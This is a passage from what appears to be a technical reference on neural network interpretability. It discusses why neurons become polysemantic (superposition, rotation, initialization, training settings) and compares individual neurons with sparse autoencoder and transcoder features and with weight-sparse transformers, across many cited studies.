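ReLU activations are never negative, so two activation vectors can be perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. If the vectors that features produce on their own are perpendicular, no neuron responds to two features. Rotation can still make a ReLU neuron polysemantic if something else keeps the neuron active, so that one feature can raise its activation and another can lower it. The neurons that Balogh found firing on around 90 per cent of tokens might work like this, but a neuron that is inactive on nearly all text probably doesn't.

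### Dividing up a limited capacity

Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, treat dimensions as a budget that the network divides among features. If all directions have length 1, a feature's capacity is

1 / (1 + the sum of its squared dot products with the other directions)

A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has capacity 1 / (1 + 1) = ½, and each feature in the three-colour arrangement has capacity 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

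*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Rock, paper and scissors each have a capacity of ⅔, and heads and tails each have a capacity of ½. These add up to 3, so the features use all three dimensions.

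The network of Scherlis and colleagues has a quadratic nonlinearity, so the best way to divide its dimensions among features can be calculated. The most important features get a full dimension each and the least important get nothing. Those in between may get a fraction of a dimension, depending on their kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average of a feature's fourth power divided by the square of the average of its square. Sharing a dimension is worthwhile only if the kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution.

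A feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability when active, and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, where p is the probability that it is active. If such features are active 5 per cent of the time, their kurtosis is 20, so the network may share dimensions among them. If they are active more than a third of the time, their kurtosis is below 3 and each feature gets a full dimension or none.

This explains why sparsity encourages superposition, but only for independent features in one kind of network. The calculation also finds the best solution, which training might not reach.

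### Shared neurons without a shortage

Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough hidden dimensions to give every feature its own. According to Shi and colleagues, some neurons still became polysemantic. Random starting weights can align two features most closely with the same neuron, and noise during training or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there.

Collisions like this are common even in a wide layer. If 100 features each start out closest to a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron on average. Because these pairings arise by chance, a new random start should pair up different features.

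This is called "incidental polysemanticity", but Ivanov and colleagues use a similar name, "incidental interference", for when features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. This sharing saves space. They contrast it with sharing that occurs because features are related. For instance, a model might represent the days of the week in one plane because their order forms a cycle. A neuron that responds to Monday and Thursday may look polysemantic to someone who hasn't noticed the cycle.

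Training choices also affect whether a neuron responds to unrelated things. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) uses a network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A fixed random projection first compresses 512 features, about eight of which are active at a time, into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the features from these. The hidden layer usually has 1,024 neurons, two for every feature.

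One test for monosemanticity activates each feature alone at full strength and records every neuron's response. A neuron's score is its largest response divided by the sum of all its responses, so a neuron with responses of 3 and 1 scores 0.75. A neuron counts as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. The test doesn't cover combinations of features, so a neuron that passes could still fire when several other features are active together.

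Networks trained with different learning rates had almost the same error but very different neurons. With the lowest rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. With the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. This makes sense because a neuron tuned to one feature also picks up a faint signal from each of the others, which a negative bias blocks. The signal arises because two random directions in 64 dimensions have a dot product of about 1/8 in size. Jermyn and colleagues then started training with all the biases at about −1 and let them shrink toward zero until the neurons began to fire. This produced mostly monosemantic neurons at every learning rate they tried, with no meaningful increase in error.

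A group of polysemantic neurons remained even then. There were 65 of them when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and 130 when it had 128. Together these neurons compute a linear function of the input that adjusts the network's confidence in its answers. Each responds to most of the features, so even an accurate list of the features that activate one wouldn't explain its role.

A shortage of neurons can also lead to polysemanticity. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse than the others with 256, 384 or 512 neurons, but slightly better with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons for a task. Having too many features active at once can also make neurons polysemantic. When about 128 features were active, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

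In a harder version of the task, where the network has to output the absolute values of the features, training often ended in polysemantic solutions even though more monosemantic ones had lower error. This is the best evidence that training can produce polysemantic neurons without any benefit, since neither a shortage of neurons nor an advantage from sharing them explains the result.

Training a network to have sparse activations can also produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes, describes a one-layer language model trained with a penalty on activations. One of its neurons responded to "it's", to "and/", and to phrases such as "many of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, but the model still made suitable predictions for each because the residual stream carried the missing information.

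The researchers then removed that route by replacing the residual stream with the MLP's output. They found a neuron that fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". The model distinguished the two by activation strength, predicting words such as "was" after a weak activation and "acy" after a strong one.

A linear output layer can distinguish even three meanings by a single neuron's activation. Suppose the scores for A, B and C are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, where x is the neuron's activation. At x = 1 the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so A scores highest. At x = 2 they are 2, 3 and 2, so B scores highest. At x = 3 they are 3, 6 and 7, so C scores highest. This neuron's three meanings don't have separate directions, so looking for overlapping directions would not find them.

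### Why computing costs more than storing

Most of the networks described so far only had to preserve features. An MLP layer usually has to compute new ones, such as an AND that detects "social" followed by "security". Elhage and colleagues found that a network can also do this with neurons shared between features. They trained one to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature, which is more than the network had. In the trained network, a neuron that helped compute one output sometimes also raised an unrelated output. Another neuron then pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

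Shi and colleagues report that Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs when few inputs are active at once. Each neuron connects to a random set of inputs and has a bias of −1. A neuron connected to inputs 2, 5 and 9 computes ReLU(x₂ + x₅ + x₉ − 1), so it fires when any two of the three are active.

The network computes whether inputs 2 and 5 are both active by averaging the neurons connected to both. Suppose each neuron is connected to any given input with probability 0.1. If inputs 2 and 5 are active, all the neurons in this group fire and the average is 1. If inputs 2 and 9 are active instead, only the tenth of the group that is also connected to 9 fires, so the average is about 0.1. The network uses many neurons for each AND and reuses each of them for many others. Someone who studied one neuron would correctly find that it responds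 to three unrelated pairs, but would learn little about how the network computes any of them.

Adler and Shavit (2024) worked out how many neurons this kind of sharing requires. Their bound applies to a network design that can compute any list of ANDs, in any order, given suitable weights. The main result, as given by Shi and colleagues, is that for N outputs, with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(N log N). By comparison, the number of dimensions needed to store N features, with only a few active at once, grows like log N.

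The difference arises because the weights have to specify a whole function, while the activations only have to specify one of its results. For example, 1,000 different ANDs can be put in 1,000! orders, and each order is a different function. Specifying one of these functions takes log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits. If each weight holds one bit and all the weights are in one square layer, the layer needs at least 93 neurons. But if at most two of the 1,000 outputs are active at once, there are only about 500,000 possible results, so the activations need only 19 bits to specify one.

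Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly reaches the bound. It has far fewer neurons than outputs, so outputs have to share neurons. The bound applies to a design that must handle every possible order, so it doesn't rule out a much smaller network for one particular function. It also doesn't show that training would find any of these solutions.

The evidence from training is mixed. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network had a lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

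Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task. The network served only half of the 100 features when they used squared error, but all of them when they raised the errors to the fourth power instead. In the second case, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, copying the first feature's activation pattern onto the second feature's neurons switched the output to the second feature.

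An error of 1 on 50 features adds up to 50 whether the errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. An error of 0.8 on all 100 features adds up to 64 when squared but only 41 when raised to the fourth power, so the fourth power favors spreading the error. This trained network clearly computes with shared neurons, but it did so only after the researchers changed the loss.

Successfully probing a layer for "social AND security" does not show that the rest of the model uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with suitable random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable.

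### Two kinds of small network that stayed hard to read

Before studying language models, Anthropic's researchers tried to understand networks that classify MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Such a network is fairly easy to understand without a hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. Adding even one hidden layer makes it hard to understand. The team trained networks with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 ReLU neurons and found that the neurons "appear inscrutable".

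They then used dictionary learning to search for overlapping features. Many of the features looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit, and a template for 0 also raised the score for 0. This fits superposition well because each image shows only one digit, so templates for different digits are never needed together and can share neurons with little interference.

But the templates could also be clusters of similar images that the network doesn't represent as separate features. The researchers had hoped that the reconstruction error would stop falling at some number of features, which would have suggested a true count, but it didn't. Reconstructing the activations accurately took either about as many features as there were images or many active features per image. They considered superposition and the possibility that small networks don't form clear abstractions, but did not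 settle on either.

A second failure came from a project on how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The researchers expected superposition, since a model can store more facts than it has neurons, and they could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer. To study memorization in a purer form, they trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random labels of 0 or 1. They knew every input and every label, but still found no meaningful intermediate steps and no small set of neurons that produced the labels. They published no details of these experiments because all the results were negative.

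Superposition seems to be a poor explanation for this second failure because it implies that the network has meaningful features hidden by overlap. With random labels, there may be no meaningful intermediate features between the two integers and the answer. If there are 10,000 pairs, the labels contain 10,000 bits of information, and no general rule can shorten them. Casper's transformer also memorized, but the bars and curves in its labels gave researchers a way to describe its neurons. A neuron in a network trained on random labels still has a complete response map, but there may be no shorter way to describe that map than to reproduce it in full.

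The neurons in such a network probably do share computations, since that saves space. But separating those computations would make the network easier to read only if each one were simple. The MNIST networks are a less certain case, because digits do have structure. Training much wider networks, with the negative starting biases that worked for Jermyn and colleagues, would be one way to test the superposition account there. If the neurons in the wider networks became clean templates, a shortage of neurons or an accident of training would be a good explanation for why the small networks were hard to read.

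### What researchers have measured in trained models

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove under what conditions a decoder works for a given set of feature directions, and Ivanov and colleagues completely describe the arrangements in the toy model when its capacity is full. Ivanov's methods apply to any weight matrix, but for a language model's MLP, someone would first have to find the feature directions, and that problem is unsolved.

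The table lists what evidence for each cause would look like in a trained model, and the closest results so far:

| Cause | Evidence it would need | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | More recoverable features than neurons | Several neurons jointly identify a phrase, but no count of features |
| Rotation | Perpendicular features spread over the same neurons | No measurement of its share |
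| Accident of initialization | Sharing despite spare neurons, with different pairs after each random start | Lecomte and colleagues observed it in trained networks with spare width |
| Training settings | Equally good models with differently readable neurons | Jermyn and colleagues, in toy models |
| Related features | A shared arrangement that the model uses | Circles for days and months in language models |

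Three Pythia neurons jointly identify the phrase "social security" (first row), which Gurnee and colleagues interpreted as a sign of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that each neuron may instead detect a single finer property, with "social security" the only phrase that has all three. Top examples can't distinguish these explanations, because even random directions produce convincing patterns.

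Engels and colleagues (2025) intervened inside language models on the planes containing the circles in the last row, and this changed the models' answers to questions about days and months. The models therefore use those planes, although Shi and colleagues note that separate features that tend to occur together could also form a circle when compressed.

The most direct numerical comparison with the toy models covers only the final layer, which scores tokens. Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *NeuronScope*, predicted that if many features overlap, a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, they found that it falls as 1/width^0.91. They treated each token as a feature and did not test whether overlapping features also make MLP neurons polysemantic.

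Kong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a shortage of neurons makes them polysemantic. They split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of connections the same. On logic tasks, this made neurons less polysemantic and raised accuracy, especially where many features had shared a neuron. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having more neurons with fewer inputs each, and less from which features were separated.

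## Neurons compared with learned features

Kong and colleagues made neurons less polysemantic by splitting them, but that produces a different model. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a second, wider network to rewrite its activations as a larger set of features. Researchers now disagree about whether these learned features are better units than neurons.

### Two ways to learn features

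A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, such as the activations of all the neurons in a layer, and tries to rebuild it from a few features. It first computes an activation for each feature, then adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

rebuilt x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder, which determines when it fires, dᵢ is its direction, and b and cᵢ are biases. Training minimizes

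‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes total activation, which pushes most features to zero. Neither term measures whether people can understand the features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the vector (3, 3) from 3 units of each of the first two features, at a penalty of 6, or from 4.24 units of the third, at a penalty of 4.24, so the penalty favours using the third alone. Encoder weights of (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1.41, 1.41), with a bias of −4.24 on the third feature, produce this result. They also represent (3, 0) with the first feature alone. But on (1, 1) all three activations are zero, so the autoencoder misses a weak version of the third feature.

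A transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer. It takes in the residual vector r that reaches the layer and tries to produce the layer's output:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · r + cᵢ)

T(r) = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

loss = ‖MLP(r) − T(r)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A transcoder is an MLP layer, but wider and with fewer units active at once, so each of its features has input and output weights. A researcher can compare these directly with the weights of a real neuron.

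Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. With autoencoders, a path through an MLP runs through all the original neurons, whose slopes change with the input, so a connection found on one sentence may not hold on the next. With transcoders, the direct effect of feature i on a later feature j at the same token is zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ), where dᵢ is feature i's decoder vector, eⱼ is feature j's encoder vector, and feature i's activation zᵢ is the only term that depends on the input.

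The encoder can also show what a feature responds to before anyone looks at text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens whose embeddings best matched the encoder included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably fires on Polish and similar surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues then examined 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not include neurons in this comparison.

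### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made the founding comparison between neurons and learned features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that they trained on a broad collection of text. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

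One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the feature barely fires to 98 per cent where it fires strongly. The feature also raises the scores of tokens used to write Arabic, although the autoencoder was trained without the model's output.

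No single neuron plays this role. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has sizeable components on at least 27 neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained the same model from a different random start and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

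To compare typical units, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from evenly spaced levels of activation, from weak to strong, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic at the top of its range. The ratings covered 412 such levels from 162 features and neurons. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A rating of 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

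In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude described what activated each unit, then used the description to judge which tokens the unit would promote. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Features do much better than neurons on both tests, though the human ratings come from one person. Some of the gap may arise because there are eight times as many features as neurons, so each feature can cover less and be easier to describe.

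The features capture most, but not all, of what the layer contributes to the model's performance. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's error rose 21 per cent as much as it does when the whole layer is set to zero. With 131,072 features, this fell to 5.5 per cent. They warn that explaining the remainder may take ever more features.

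Features could also reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

### Why training for sparse neurons failed

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train a model whose neurons were monosemantic. They penalized activations and, in the extreme case, allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. That limit kept features from overlapping, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

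A small calculation shows why. Suppose four features are equally likely and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off:

- If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model is certain of the answer a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

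The second neuron responds to two unrelated things and improves the model. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, because language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, which can reward such neurons. A sparse autoencoder is trained with squared error, which doesn't create the same incentive.

### About 200 neurons for subject and verb

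Bricken's ratings concern what individual units respond to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* how many units a model needs for a task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, a standard test of subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do".

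The test has four types of sentence, each with 300 pairs for choosing the units and 40 for checking them. The measure is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. Arora and colleagues set everything outside the chosen circuit to its mean and calculated

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit alone − gap with everything ablated) / (gap in the intact model − gap with everything ablated)

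If the gap is 4 for the intact model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.94. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model. If that leaves a gap of 0.6, the same formula gives 0.03, so little of the ability remains outside the circuit.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look bad partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, instead of neuron activations. These coordinates were probably an obvious baseline because researchers usually train autoencoders for MLP layers on that vector. But the output has no privileged basis, and a single neuron's contribution can be spread over all 4,096 coordinates. Circuits made from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from these coordinates.

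Autoencoder features still needed somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing how they ranked the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's effect over several steps between two inputs, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. They switched to a method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current input. A circuit of about 200 neurons then came close to perfect on both measures. (They count the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two.)

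They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons this identified, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they changed the activations of one group at a time, the model's top answer changed for five of the six groups. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The 234 neurons they didn't pick may be harder to interpret.

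### A small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons

The agreement test doesn't require a neuron to have only one meaning. Suppose a neuron fires on plural subjects and on Korean text. The test sentences contain no Korean, so the neuron works as well in this test as one that fires only on plural subjects. Bricken's neuron, which fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, could belong to four small circuits and seem to have a single meaning in each.

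Circuits probably share neurons. If every ability needed 200 neurons of its own, Llama's 459,000 neurons would be enough for about 2,300 abilities. With 10,000 abilities of that size, each neuron would belong to more than four circuits on average. Nobody knows how many abilities a language model has or how large most of their circuits are, but subject-verb agreement is only one small part of English grammar, which suggests there are many.

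In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested neurons on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks designed for sparse autoencoders. Across five models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, they found that neurons and autoencoder features scored in a similar range on all eight measures.

Some of these measures don't separate good units from bad ones very well. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that used a few features to detect a property were right 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for neurons. A transformer with random weights scored 79.8 per cent. Neurons were less prone than features to splitting a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, over several units, but the random transformer did nearly as well as the neurons. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence for neurons than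 they appear.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no similar neuron, and suggested that transcoders may produce features the model doesn't use. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many of the features that fire most often are close copies of neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder matches a neuron's input weights and its decoder matches the same neuron's output weights, with both cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. These models have gated neurons, each with two sets of input weights. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to the sum of the two sets if its activation is positive, and to their difference if its activation is negative. They therefore count each neuron as two units.

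Matches this close don't arise by chance, since two unrelated directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But "copy" is a loose description. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which leaves about half of the feature's squared length outside the neuron's direction.

The next table gives results from two thirds of the way through several models, with a threshold of 0.6:

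| Model | Neuron features, share of all features | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32,000 features) | 39.4% | 64.9% |

Most features don't resemble a neuron, but the ones that do fire more than ten times as often on average, so they account for many of the activations on a typical token. This largely reconciles the two papers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron-like features are almost absent from the early layers and don't account for half of all activations until around the middle layers.

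Neuron features also seem to account for most of the transcoder's accuracy in matching how the layer's output changes with its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a small change in the input affects the output of the real layer and of the transcoder. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while the other features together gave about 0.05.

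Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts and checked which features appeared in both. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, and nearly half of these were neuron features. They take this as evidence that much of the remaining dictionary is arbitrary. But the result depends on the type of transcoder. Another type, with 262,000 features, had 67,000 that recurred, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. They don't explain the other recurring features, which could be real structure that no single neuron represents.

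### Strong activations and the full range

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran their test on transcoder features, measuring how easily a unit's examples can be told apart. Neurons did as well as the features on examples from the highest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activations.

The neuron features suggest how a transcoder improves on a neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fires only on inputs that activate its neuron, and on only about a third of them. It can therefore exclude many of the inputs that make the neuron hard to describe.

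This may partly explain why neurons did so badly in Bricken's ratings, which gave weak activations the same weight as strong ones. Both ways of sampling are reasonable. A single strong activation affects the model's output more than a weak one, but weak activations are far more common, so a description that ignores them leaves out most of the neuron's activity.

### Word pairs that no neuron stands for

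Learned features have the clearest advantage over neurons in detecting specific word combinations. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they searched the first six layers for the unit that best distinguished text containing the full pair from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit.

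In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 per cent of the pairs with transcoder features and for none with neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7 and 0.6 per cent. With a plainer transcoder for Qwen, the figure was 2.6 per cent, so the training method greatly affects which features a transcoder finds.

The neurons do contain the information. In every one of Gemma's first six layers, a classifier using eight neurons distinguished the pairs almost perfectly, nearly as well as one using eight features. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same with three neurons for "social security". A researcher who wants one unit per word pair therefore needs the transcoder, but its success doesn't show that the model itself treats the pair as a unit.

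Features can also separate meanings in later layers. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 respond, none of them specific to red. The transcoder has features specific to red, each a mixture of two to four neurons.

### The case for each unit

Researchers who prefer learned features argue that a unit is only useful if you can say what it means. Bricken and colleagues call the neuron "not a natural unit for human understanding", and they would have missed their Arabic feature completely if they had looked only at neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues add that transcoders let researchers read the connections between features from fixed weights. Features also allow more precise experiments than neurons do, because a researcher can remove Arabic without removing the other languages that share its neurons.

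Researchers who prefer neurons respond that the model actually computes with them. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the layer's output, whereas a dictionary leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues also note that neurons need no extra training, so a researcher can follow them through every stage of a model's development. A larger dictionary may split one concept among many features. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. Arora and colleagues think it prudent to "exhaust the neuron basis first" until researchers know more about the true features.

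Reconstruction error is also an unreliable guide to which unit is better. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to the layer's output. This reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but the model's predictions more accurately. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear correction is trained partly to match the original model's predictions.

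The two sides are partly answering different questions. The word pairs are evidence for using features to catalogue what information a layer contains. I think an account of how a late layer affects the answer should start with neurons and add features where a neuron's examples fall into unrelated groups.

### Models with mostly zero weights

A third approach is to train a model that needs no translation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons were active, which still allowed each neuron to combine information from everywhere. (Gao and colleagues also limited activations, but only mildly,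 to one in four.)

This gives the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning that they usually lack, because rotating the stream would fill in the zeros.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its mean activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

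One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer do most of the preparation:

1. Neuron 985 is positive on both types of opening quote, so it detects that a string has begun.
2. Neuron 460 is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

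The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues are confident in this account, although they hand-picked the circuits they studied because they seemed simple.

Another circuit made it possible to predict a mistake. To decide whether a nested list needs two closing brackets, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

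Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to extend to the most capable models. Some units also remain polysemantic, especially in harder tasks. This is consistent with Bricken's four-feature calculation, which still applies because sparse models are also trained to predict the next token.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models, including the small Pythia-70M.

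### Applying these results to small transformers

The best results for neurons come from models with at least a billion parameters, mostly from their later layers. Bricken's one-layer model is the most similar to the small transformers in this reference, and its neurons did badly. It had to handle all kinds of text with 512 neurons, while Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 in each of its 34 layers. The one-layer model's only MLP layer is both its first and its last, so we can't tell whether to expect the readable neurons of a late layer or the mixed ones of an early layer. The good results in Llama don't show that neurons are good units in a small language model.

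Transformers trained on a single task have far fewer properties to represent. In modular addition, three numbers describe a neuron's main wave, and an integral explains what its cluster computes. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer might divide each wave into features for different ranges of the angle. These features could be easy to label, but their number would depend on the dictionary size and penalty strength, and the formula would be harder to see.

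Small transformers could also help settle some of the dispute. On Casper's grid of 12,769 pairs, a researcher could completely map every neuron and every transcoder feature, including their weak activations. Training several transcoders from different random starts would take little compute and would show whether the features that recur are the ones that copy neurons. OthelloGPT offers a more direct test. If the neurons that match rules in layers 5 and 6 are natural units, transcoders for those layers should repeatedly learn features that match them. If the transcoders instead learn cleaner rules spread over several neurons, and removing those combinations affects the predicted moves more specifically than removing single neurons does, the learned features would be the better description.
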